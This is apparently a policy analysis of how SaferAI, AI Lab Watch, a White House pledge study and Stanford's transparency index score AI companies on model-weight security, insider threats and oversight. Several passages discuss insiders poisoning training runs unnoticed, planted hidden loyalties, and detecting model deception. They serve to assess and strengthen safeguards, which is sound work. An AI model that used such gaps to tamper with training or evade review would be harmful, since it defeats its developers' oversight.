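SaferAI also rates each framework on whether independent experts will verify that the security is good enough, and it uses this rating as the containment score if it is higher than the weighted average. A company that published almost nothing about its defences but committed to an audit process that SaferAI rated at 90% would therefore score 90% for containment. This is a sensible option for security, because an auditor can examine details that would help an attacker if the company made them public.

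So far, the option has made no difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest verification ratings, but at 25% these are well below the 40% that each already had. Anthropic described what it expected its audits to include without firmly committing to them. OpenAI requires independent security audits for models at its "High" capability threshold but gives no detail for the more dangerous "Critical" threshold. Even a high verification rating would reflect only a company's promise of an audit, not the audit's result.

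The table gives all twelve companies' scores. The security thresholds column comes from a different group of criteria, which covers how strong a company's security has to be.

| Company | Definition | Proof | Outside verification | Containment score | Security thresholds | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 90% | 50% | 0% | 74% | 25% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% | 10% | 49% | 25% | 18% |
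| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 5% | 33% |
| G42 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 34% | 45% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 13% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 63% | 20% |
| Cohere | 25% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| Meta | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
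| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 16% |

Amazon earned its 74% with nearly three pages on security. It names the encryption standards that protect model data and the versions of a model saved during training. To reach any model system or data, engineers must belong to an approved permission group and log in from a company-managed device with a physical security token. A central security team must approve every AI project. SaferAI's main complaint about the definition was that Amazon does not explain how protection would change for a more dangerous model.

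Amazon scored 50% for proof in large part because it uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software does what its specification requires. Amazon applies them to critical security code, such as encryption and authorisation, and automatically rejects any update that fails a proof. SaferAI gave only partial credit because Amazon did not show that its measures as a whole would keep attackers out.

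Much of what Amazon describes is the security of AWS, the cloud service it sells to other businesses, so Amazon has a commercial reason to write about security at length. SaferAI assumed that the measures apply to all of Amazon's current models.

Microsoft scored 49% because it ties specific measures to capability levels for high-risk models but offers little proof that the measures are enough. Google DeepMind scored 25% for proof because it tests its security but doesn't show beforehand that its measures will be sufficient. It also scored 25% for definition, probably because it adopts the RAND security levels as goals without RAND's list of concrete measures.

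xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". SaferAI gave this 0%, although on its own scale a bare acknowledgement can earn 10%. The score reflects what xAI published, and xAI could be guarding its weights better than Amazon without earning a single point.

### Which attackers the security should stop

A security threshold is a target, such as being able to stop a cybercrime group, and containment measures are the steps taken to reach it. SaferAI gives half the threshold score for describing the target in words and half for making it measurable.

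Google DeepMind scored highest overall at 63%, the rounded average of 75% for description and 50% for measurability. It assigns a RAND security level to each dangerous capability and explains the choice. OpenAI averaged 5%, with 10% for description and 0% for measurability, because it did not state what level of security would be sufficient. G42 scored highest for description, at 90%. It aims to make it highly unlikely that criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups could obtain the weights of its more capable models, but it sets no measurable target.

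Anthropic is the only company besides Google to get any credit for measurability. It got 10% for estimating that its ASL-3 tier of safeguards would need 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. This staffing share measures effort, and a company could reach it with a large security team that did nothing about insiders.

Companies that do well on either targets or measures often do badly on the other. Google names its target but describes little of how it will meet it. Amazon describes its defences at length but is vague about whom they should stop. It says it aims to keep "malicious actors" from reaching the weights or the model's guardrails. SaferAI asked it to explain what that term covers, since readers can't tell whether Amazon's own employees are included.

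SaferAI also scores whether companies promise to stop development if they cannot put the required protections in place, and no company scores above 50%. Anthropic promised to pause training comparable or more capable models until it met its ASL-3 security standard. Amazon promised not to deploy a model without suitable safeguards, but did not promise to stop developing it. Amazon's promise therefore does not cover the period before release, when an insider could already steal or alter the model.

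### How much security counts

SaferAI's published weights show how much each subject contributes to the overall score.

| Subject | Calculation | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Containment measures | 25% × 50% × 35% | 4.4% |
| Assurance processes | 25% × 50% × 30% | 3.8% |
| External auditors | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| Internal audit | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| Security thresholds | 25% × 65% × 30% × 35% | 1.7% |
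| Whistleblowing and speak-up culture | 25% × 10% × 33.3% | 0.8% |

For containment measures, the three factors are the weights of risk treatment, of mitigation within risk treatment, and of containment within mitigation. The 74-percentage-point gap between Amazon and xAI therefore changes the overall score by only about 3.2 points. The 58-point gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI on thresholds changes it by about one point.

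This is why Amazon can have the most detailed security section and still share sixth place with Microsoft. If xAI copied Amazon's section and SaferAI gave it the same marks, xAI's overall score would rise from 16% to about 19%, which is higher than Amazon's and Microsoft's scores.

Measures against insiders count for even less. Suppose a company published a full account of how it vets staff, limits their access and monitors what they do, and SaferAI raised its definition score from 50% to 75%. Its containment score would rise by 15 points and its overall score by about 0.7. Appointing an executive risk officer in its framework would add slightly more, about 0.75 points, if its score on that criterion rose from zero to 90%.

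### What SaferAI credits on insiders and tampering

None of the 65 criteria deals specifically with insiders, two-person approval or tampering with training. The glossary lists insider threat programmes as one example of a containment measure. Containment, as defined there, is meant to keep "unauthorized parties", such as states and cybercriminals, from obtaining weights or sensitive data. Like METR's description of weight security, this leaves out employees with authorised access. It also leaves out anyone who changes a model without copying it.

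Companies can still earn credit for controls on staff as part of a broader description. Amazon's permission groups and security tokens counted towards its 90% for definition. Meta wrote that access to its most dangerous models would be "strictly limited to a small number of experts", which helped it score 75% for describing its security thresholds. Such a limit is a measure rather than a target, but Meta scored only 10% on containment measures.

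Amazon also mentions insider threat teams, which are helping build ways to track advanced attackers. SaferAI quotes this passage under a governance criterion about tracking risks rather than under containment, and gave Amazon 25% on that governance criterion.

SaferAI lists six categories of measures in Anthropic's lower tier, ASL-2. One is "workforce", where staff vetting would be expected, but SaferAI's scoring notes give only the category headings. The notes also attribute to Anthropic a passage that gives "advanced insider threat programs" as an example of containment. That passage may not be Anthropic's, because it opens by defining "containment measures", which is SaferAI's own term. For ASL-3, which applied to Anthropic's latest models at the time, SaferAI found mostly outcomes and examples.

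In its assessments of Amazon's and Anthropic's containment, SaferAI quotes no measure that requires a second person to approve changes to training data, code or settings. Amazon's closest equivalent is its central security review, which applies to whole projects. An engineer who added poisoned examples to an approved project's training data might never trigger another review.

Some of Amazon's safeguards could make tampering harder. Its security target covers guardrails as well as weights, because an intruder with access to the guardrails could remove them. Its automatic proofs protect critical security code from faulty changes, though Amazon does not list training code as covered. It also reviews data at several stages of training and removes material that could lead to unsafe behaviour. SaferAI counts this review as a deployment measure, meaning a safeguard against misuse by customers.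 The review might catch crude poisoning, but probably not poisoning by an insider who knew how the review worked.

G42 writes in its framework that its safeguards against misuse assume nobody has breached the security of its development environment. An insider who tampered with training would have breached it, so this assumption excludes that threat. SaferAI gave G42 10% for stating the assumption, under a criterion on whether companies spell out what their assurance processes depend on.

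Assurance processes are the part of the rating most relevant to hidden loyalties. SaferAI's examples include studying a model's internal workings for signs of deception and testing detection methods on models that researchers have trained to misbehave. Such methods might also find a planted loyalty, but the criteria are about models that develop bad goals by themselves. The scores are poor, with OpenAI leading at 30% and a median of 6%. OpenAI lists properties a safe model should have, including the right values, but gives no measurable test for them.

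Scores on SaferAI's whistleblowing criterion vary widely. Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, OpenAI 25%, and Google DeepMind and Meta zero. Anthropic promised an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the executive in charge of its scaling policy. OpenAI mentions a whistleblowing policy in its framework but does not promise protection from retaliation there. Google scored zero because SaferAI grades only what is in the framework, and Google left out the whistleblowing policy it described to the Future of Life Institute.

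The governance criteria also cover oversight of executives. OpenAI earned 90% for a board committee that oversees safety and can demand information from management. Its board can also reverse management's decisions. Anthropic earned 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that receives safety reports. These bodies could restrain an executive who wanted to release a dangerous model. They would help less against one who secretly altered a training run, because the reports they receive come from inside the company and mainly concern capabilities and safeguards.

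### Anthropic's change on insiders in May 2025

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that SaferAI scored took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the company's commitment on insiders. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop. The new version changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled employee acting alone or an unskilled employee working for a foreign government.

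The attackers in scope still included other "internal employees", along with criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies, but the change left out some of the people best placed to take the weights. RAND's SL3, by comparison, is supposed to withstand insiders with significant access.

About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model needed this level of protection, but applied it as a precaution because it could not rule out the need. The company described the security measures as protection against non-state threats.

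The timing made it look as if Anthropic had lowered the standard in order to meet it. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and referred readers to a changelog for details. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the company had weakened its standard without justification. They think a company should make such changes well before it develops the model concerned, and explain why its earlier analysis overestimated the risk.

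In explaining version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic argued that some protections it had once envisaged for later, more dangerous models would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, such as preventing misuse by state-level actors. That may be fair for foreign intelligence services, but it does not explain why a sophisticated employee with no link to a state should fall outside ASL-3.

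SaferAI lists the May 2025 change among those that lowered Anthropic's scores, and writes that it prevented a higher score. It does not publish what Anthropic would have scored otherwise, but the loss can be roughly bounded using the weights of the criteria. SaferAI discusses the change under its criterion for describing security thresholds, where Anthropic scored 50%. A score of 75% would have added about 0.2 percentage points to the overall score. SaferAI also criticises the exclusion of insiders when assessing whether thresholds are based on risk analysis, a criterion on which Anthropic scored 10%. A score of 25% would have added another 0.5 points. With both increases, Anthropic's overall score would have been about 35% instead of 34%.

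SaferAI also describes the change incorrectly. In its summary, SaferAI writes that Anthropic went from requiring protection against highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders to requiring protection against sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic says it excluded both of these groups from the requirement. SaferAI's criticism still holds, because the commitment did become narrower.

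Elsewhere, SaferAI quotes the old wording of the exclusion, although it was scoring the new version. It makes a similar mistake with Google DeepMind, praising the company for naming three governance councils that, according to the paper itself, Google had removed from its latest framework. Some mistakes are likely with 780 scores to keep up to date, and readers can find them only because SaferAI publishes its reasoning.

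### The case for grading documents alone

In 2024, SaferAI also considered research papers and model documentation. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for dropping these sources. A framework is a formal commitment to future conduct, while a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned. Large companies publish more, which could give them an advantage. And the documentation for new models varies so much, even within one company, that it is hard to score consistently.

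SaferAI acknowledges that rating published frameworks may give too low a score to a company with strong but unpublished protections, and too high a score to one that breaks detailed promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. On the first problem, SaferAI says it chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. It considers any legal liability from detailed promises part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

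This defence is convincing for policies such as who approves a release or whether whistleblowers are protected, because a company loses little by publishing them and outsiders can then hold it to them. It is weaker for security, where publishing exactly how the company detects suspicious behaviour could help an employee evade it. Companies can also score through outside verification, which partly solves this problem.

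California's SB 53 may also lead companies to say less about insiders. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, so a detailed promise carries a risk that a vague one does not. SaferAI's scores reward companies for saying more, but 0.7 points is a small incentive.

SaferAI judges whether a framework describes a measure, not whether the measure works. A company could get full credit for appointing auditors who lacked the expertise or independence to find anything. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. For example, Amazon scored highest for defining containment measures, and G42 for describing security thresholds. SaferAI suggests that the leading developers could learn from these examples, but also that companies under less pressure to carry out their promises may find it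 easier to make detailed ones.

Some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic's 34% is based on the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI left out a separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 because it considered the older policy more comprehensive.

### SaferAI's part in G42's framework

SaferAI helped write the G42 framework that it later graded. It discloses this several times in the paper but does not say which parts it worked on. G42 credits SaferAI and the research group METR with helping refine its list of dangerous capabilities.

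G42 came third overall with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It has the top score for describing security thresholds, for a management committee on risk and for external audits. It ties with Anthropic on whistleblowing. SaferAI also lists as a strength that G42 named the outside collaborators, including SaferAI, who helped it choose which risks to focus on.

This does not prove favouritism, because people who help write a framework tend to include what they think a good one needs, and it then does well when they grade it by the same standards. SaferAI also gave G42 zero on several criteria, including naming who is responsible for each risk and planning assurance processes. Still, G42 is the only one of the twelve companies with disclosed drafting help from SaferAI, and the paper describes no check on G42's scores by anyone outside SaferAI.

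## AI Lab Watch's security scores

Zach Stein-Perlman alone chose AI Lab Watch's criteria, set the weights and did the scoring. He published the first version in April 2024 and replaced it in May 2025 with one he wrote from scratch. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect later changes, such as Anthropic's new policy of February 2026. They still matter because he held security to a very high standard, and because he and his readers argued in public about whether outsiders can score security at all.

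### The 2024 version

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He collected actions that companies could take to make AI safer, and used public information to judge how far each company took them. He originally wanted the scorecard to attract attention, but realised a few weeks before launch that it probably wouldn't. He wrote that a scorecard built for publicity would need a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts to do the scoring, and he expected someone else to produce one soon. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published scorecards before the end of 2024.

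Security had its own category in this version, but some of the points most relevant to insiders were under internal governance. A reader posting as Dan H calculated that whistleblower policies made up 30% of the internal governance score and avoiding non-disparagement agreements another 20%. He objected that companies got no credit for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. An audit committee could check whether controls on staff work in practice, so leaving it out weakened the scorecard's coverage of insider threats.

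Stein-Perlman was more specific about access in his October 2024 post *What AI companies should do*. In a footnote listing "less important or more speculative actions", he recommended limiting uploads to protect the weights and using access controls that require more than one person. He also suggested asking the US government to help vet employees. He did not say whether the multi-person controls should cover changes to training code or data.

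By then he was also less sure about whistleblowing. He wanted companies to have a good internal process for raising safety concerns and to drop non-disparagement terms. But he did not confidently recommend that responsible companies make it easier for staff to take concerns to outsiders, because some ways of doing so have significant downsides and the benefits are smaller at such companies. This reasoning works less well for insider threats, because a responsible company can still employ someone who tampers with a model. If that person is an executive, colleagues may have nobody inside the company they can safely tell.

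### Preparing for extreme security

The 2025 version graded seven companies in seven categories. These were AI Lab Watch's scores as of 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
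| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prep for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk info sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

To score well on "Prep for extreme security", a company had to be preparing to protect its model weights and code from the most capable state attackers, even if those attackers made the attack a top priority. This protection is roughly SL5, the highest RAND level, and had to be ready by the time AI "massively boosts R&D".

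The row's 12% weight is nearly three times what SaferAI gives containment measures, but the row had almost no effect on the results. It added 0.6 points to Google DeepMind's overall score, about 0.4 to Anthropic's and nothing to anyone else's. If Stein-Perlman had dropped the row and scaled up the others, Anthropic would have scored about 31%, Google DeepMind 23% and OpenAI 20%, which is the same order.

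*What AI companies should do* explains the reasoning behind such a standard. Operating under extreme security is expensive, and he did not think it was necessary yet, so he wanted companies to be able to switch it on within about three months. He suggested that it should cost at most $10 billion to set up and $10 billion a year to run, and slow research by no more than 75%. A company that could secure its weights only by practically stopping research would not count as prepared.

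Stein-Perlman thought AI able to massively speed up research could plausibly appear as early as 2027, and that companies should be ready before then. AI could do much of the security work by then, so he advised companies to start with physical work it could not speed up, such as building or refitting data centres.

He worried mainly that someone might steal a model that accelerates AI research and use it to build better ones. The original developer would then lose the lead that might have let it slow down for safety. He focused on weights and code rather than research secrets, partly because guarding secrets as strictly would stop staff from talking to people outside the company, which could make them think less clearly.

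The row therefore covers insiders only by implication. A state that badly wanted the weights might recruit an employee, so a company prepared for such an attack would need strict controls on its own staff. Tampering gets even less attention. Stein-Perlman's August 2025 post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* mentions in parentheses that some unspecified aspects of security would also help against data poisoning and secret loyalties.

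### Why almost every company scored zero

The companies' published plans fell well short of this standard. According to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4, OpenAI intended to write a stricter standard later, and xAI had published nothing about future security.

Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights from states, but AI Lab Watch's evaluator saw no detailed plan and did not think the company was on track. Google DeepMind still scored two points higher than Anthropic on this row, but a gap that small means very little when one person makes the judgements.

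A large part of the explanation is that SL5 security would slow development, so a company that adopted it alone would fall behind its competitors. Stein-Perlman accepted this and thought that even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 unilaterally. That is consistent with the row, which grades companies on preparing for extreme security rather than operating under it now. But preparing also costs money and takes years, and a company has less reason to start if it expects its competitors not to.

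Companies also lacked a full standard to work towards. Thiergart and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026 as a 45-page draft, version 0.1. Some of its requirements approximate the security capabilities of governments, because private methods may not be enough. The draft also notes where governments may eventually have to be involved. A low score on the row in 2025 therefore partly reflected how young the field was.

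One advantage of such a strict standard is that readers are unlikely to mistake the best company for a safe one, since Google DeepMind led this category with only 5%. A company also could not expect to score well by publishing a long account of ordinary security measures.

The disadvantage is that the row hardly distinguishes between companies. OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek all score zero, whatever the differences in their defences. A company that moved from SL2 to SL3 would be much better protected against criminals and its own staff, but its score might barely rise because the scale is built around the most capable states. *Implications of the AI security gap* (2025) argues that a company's level of security matters even if it cannot withstand top state operations. It also argues that sabotage alone is enough to cause a catastrophe, which is a reason to care about insiders who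 can alter a model but not copy it.

All seven security scores also stayed the same between July 2025 and the final version of the site, though Stein-Perlman raised OpenAI's score for misuse prevention from 5% to 9% and the risk assessment scores of Meta and xAI from 1% to 6%.

### What his written judgements add

That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, so their case for safety began to depend partly on keeping extremists from getting the weights. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman assessed each company's claim. He considered SL3, a much lower standard than the one in his scorecard, appropriate for the models of the time.

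| Company | What it claimed in 2025 | Stein-Perlman's view | Score for extreme security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups, but not against insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights | Adequate if true, but the exclusion is dubious | 3% |
| Google DeepMind | Has implemented SL2 | Credible, but not enough for its current models | 5% |
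| OpenAI | Has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, with no attackers named | Probably slightly above SL2 | 0% |
| xAI | Secure enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing | Very implausible | 0% |

These judgements separate OpenAI from xAI, which the scores do not. They also rank Anthropic's claimed protection above Google's, while the scorecard ranks Google higher. The judgements are about security in 2025, and the scorecard is about preparation for a more dangerous future. A reader who looked only at the scorecard could easily mistake 5% and 3% for a comparison of current defences.

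The scores also leave out Stein-Perlman's argument about Anthropic's May 2025 decision to exclude more insiders from the threats its security standard covers. He pointed out that many outside attackers can hack an insider's account and gain that insider's access, so a company that is vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. If he is right, the exclusion also weakens Anthropic's promise about criminal hackers. The extent depends on how many employees can request access and whether Anthropic would notice unusual activity on a hijacked account.

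Even the meaning of "insider" is open to dispute. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the word in Anthropic's policy means people who work at Anthropic, so the exclusion for insiders does not cover employees of the cloud companies that run its models, such as Amazon and Google. If "insiders" instead includes everyone with persistent access to the relevant systems, whoever employs them, Anthropic has promised much less. A grader working from public text has to choose one of these readings before giving a score.

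### The argument over Google's security

Two days after the 2024 launch, Dan H wrote that, to his understanding, Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had much more experience protecting assets. Stein-Perlman replied that he had the same impression, but that objective criteria based on public information could not easily capture the quality of a company's security. He said he had put disclaimers about this in several places, including the homepage, and asked for criteria that would reflect what Google did well.

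Dan H's answer shows how hard that is. He didn't know what a good checklist would look like, though he thought someone could perhaps create one. He mentioned that Google used YubiKeys, physical keys that staff need to log in, while other companies didn't reliably do even this. In a longer comment on another forum, he called the security scores suspicious and thought they might even be backward. He argued that the older technology companies should be well ahead of start-ups, because cloud companies have to be highly secure and that security takes years to build.

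His argument is a reasonable starting assumption, since a company that has defended a large cloud business for years has probably learned things that a start-up has not. But experience in keeping intruders out is weaker evidence about training integrity, because a physical key doesn't stop an engineer who is entitled to log in. If a grader gave credit for reputation, companies with a long record in ordinary security could score well without showing that they had any controls on changes to training.

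The 2025 version ranked Google DeepMind first for security, but this does not settle the matter in Dan H's favour, because Microsoft also runs a large cloud business and scored zero.

### Whether promises should earn points

Some of the 2024 criteria on safeguards against misuse required specific measures that made little sense for models that were not yet dangerous. Stein-Perlman suggested that a company might also earn the points by saying or demonstrating that it was ready to introduce a measure, if it had a sensible threshold for doing so. He conceded that it would be awkward if companies could score just by saying they would do something.

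A reader who had given feedback on the project replied that this should not be allowed for security at all. He said companies should have to show that their weights are actually secure, and he could not think of any demonstration of mere readiness that would fully convince him. The closest he came was a model-hosting server that could withstand well-funded penetration testers (specialists hired to break in), which he considered reasonable evidence for part of a company's security.

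By 2025, Stein-Perlman was similarly sceptical of promises. He wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic's plan to protect its weights from states sounded great, but that without more detail it was no better than "trust us". He expected companies to abandon their security plans because strong security is costly, and noted that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow weaker safeguards if competitors do not match them. In July 2026, Axios reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. Because that finding covers safety in general, it supports his suspicion of promises more than his prediction about security.

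A grader who gives no credit for promises has very little to score, because companies publish far more about what they intend to do than about what they have tested. In *What AI companies should do*, Stein-Perlman had proposed that companies partly remedy this by publishing a penetration tester's summary with the sensitive details removed. This would be better evidence than a policy document, but testers who try to break in from outside learn little about what an engineer with a valid login could do. To test for insider threats, the company would have to give some testers an ordinary employee's access and ask them to steal the weights or alter a training run.

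### Words and numbers

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and that the weights and the scores on particular criteria were largely judgement calls. When he announced the 2025 version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said he did not feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

One reader asked why the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information. He said he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. A site designer added that the numbers helped people find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Readers could click on any score to see its details.

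Another reader thought it silly to score companies on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. On the security row, 100% fairly clearly means that a company is doing what it should to be ready in time for attacks by the most capable states. The low scores are harder to interpret. Anthropic's 3% reflects Stein-Perlman's judgement that the company had done slightly more than nothing, and his written reasons are more useful than the figure. The figure does not mean that Anthropic had a 3% chance of stopping such an attack, or that it had done 3% of the work needed to prepare for one.

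## Scorecards based on government pledges and transparency

AI Lab Watch's scores rested on one person's judgement. Two scorecards by university researchers rely less on individual judgement, because they use only yes-or-no indicators and two people score each indicator independently. One scores companies against promises they made to the White House. The other, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, counts what companies disclose about their models and how they build them. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, and the pledge study took its method from the index.

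### What companies promised about insiders

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed up in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The third commitment was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights, including against insiders.

The September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* limits commitments that mention particular models to models more powerful than the company's best at the time. A company could therefore keep its word without changing how it protected its existing models.

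*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies in August 2025. It turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each using the pledge's own wording, and gave each company one point or none per indicator. Three indicators cover the security of model weights.

| Indicator | What the company promised | What earned the point |
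|---|---|---|
| Model weight cybersecurity practices | To keep and use the weights in "an appropriately secure environment" | Security controls specifically around the weights; general cloud security did not count |
| Insider threat detection program | A "robust" programme, consistent with how the company protects its most valuable trade secrets | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services |
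| Limiting weight-level access to relevant personnel | To limit access to people "whose job function requires it" | Limits on access to the weights themselves; limits on access to data or code did not count |

The rule about data and code is a fair reading of a pledge about weights, but it leaves out training integrity. Inflection received no credit for restricting access to its data and code, although an engineer would need that access to poison a training run. None of the other 27 indicators covers changes to training either. One commitment concerns the "provenance" of AI-generated images and audio, not of training data.

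### Which companies earned the points

| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat detection | Limited access | Weight security score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% | 83% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% | 73% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% | 77% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% | 67% |
| Meta | No | No | No | 0% | 67% |
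| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | No | 0% | 13–53% |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 100% | 47% |

Anthropic was the only company to earn the insider-threat point with evidence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that an insider risk programme existed under its lower tier, ASL-2. Anthropic also earned the secure-environment point because it was introducing two-party controls and a framework for preventing software tampering, specifically to protect weights. Both measures could also make models harder to tamper with, though the scorers credited them only as protection for weights. Anthropic missed the third point because its policy described access-management tools but didn't state that they limited access to the weights.

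OpenAI described secure research environments and an internal service, AccessManager, that controls who can reach sensitive resources such as weights. Microsoft described security controls specific to its models and said it logs access requests to find anomalies. This logging is part of an insider-threat programme, but it counted only towards Microsoft's score for limiting access, because the company did not describe such a programme for its own models or AI services. Google got a point for saying that only staff with a business need have access, and Amazon got one for describing how its cloud service protects weights.

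Some companies came close. Meta said it intended to set up insider-threat detection but gave no evidence that it had. Nvidia and Salesforce sell related services to customers, but neither clearly said it used them to protect its own AI work.

Palantir got all three points because Wang and colleagues did not consider it a frontier developer. This explains why the paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Together, the 16 companies earned 8 of 48 possible points (17%) without Palantir's default points and 11 (23%) with them. Wang and colleagues kept both figures in the conference version. The lower one is more informative, since Palantir's points reflect no evidence of security. By either figure, companies did worse on this commitment than on any other. Their average across all 30 indicators was 53%.

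### How the study treated silence

Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They searched each company's main documents, used an AI search tool to find more, and gave a zero if they found too little evidence or none. Meta, which had stated an intention, and Adobe, which had said nothing, therefore both scored zero.

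A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and it was not the one on security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a company may have security reasons for not describing how it detects insider threats. They still think it is fair to judge companies on public evidence, because the pledges were public and the companies say they support transparency.

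They also point out that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, which suggests that others could disclose more without harm. Only Anthropic met the indicator for insider-threat detection, so there is little precedent for that kind of disclosure. But Anthropic disclosed little more than the existence of its programme, which seems unlikely to help anyone steal model weights.

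Companies did not always lose points for saying nothing. Those whose main models produce no images or audio got full marks for watermarking, as Palantir did for weight security. Meta got no such allowance for weight security, although anyone could download the weights of the model it was scored on, Llama 3.3. That seems right, because Meta also had unreleased models to protect.

### A sentence in a policy and a working programme

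Yes-or-no scoring is easy to repeat. Another researcher can check a score by looking for an insider risk programme in Anthropic's policy, without deciding whether the description deserves 50% or 75%, as SaferAI's scorers must. Wang and colleagues also published a justification for each of their 480 scores. Even so, their two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of the scores, compared with about half if both had guessed at random. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the pledges' vague wording.

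However, the score does not measure a programme's quality. The companies had promised a "robust" programme that matched the protection of their most valuable secrets, but the scoring rule required neither robustness nor that level of protection. A company whose investigators review access logs every day would get one point, and so would a company whose policy merely mentioned an understaffed programme. The point does not show which of these companies Anthropic more closely resembles. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude more insiders from its ASL-3 standard would not have changed its score either, because the indicator covers only whether a programme exists.

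Wang and colleagues accept that yes-or-no indicators can leave out valuable information and suggest that others could use their evidence to build finer scales. One option is to split the insider indicator into several, such as whether the programme covers contractors and whether outsiders have tested it. This would keep the scoring simple, but it would require companies to publish much more than they do now.

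Each indicator is worth 1/30 of the overall score. OpenAI came first overall without earning the point for insider threats, so the ranking doesn't show which company is best protected against its own staff. The study was a one-off, and its scores still describe what companies had published by the end of 2024.

The paper mainly recommends that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. It suggests that companies report on their progress after six months. For the insider pledge, such a report could have distinguished companies that had a programme from those that only planned one, although it would still have been self-reported.

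### Credit for describing measures against theft

The third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index came out on 9 December 2025, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an announcement from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41, but the two averages are not directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same and the team made several others stricter.

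To pass one of the new indicators, on model theft, a company must disclose the security measures it uses to prevent unauthorised copying or public release of the model weights. The definition covers a leak by an employee as well as a break-in by a hacker, but it does not mention insiders or set a minimum level of protection.

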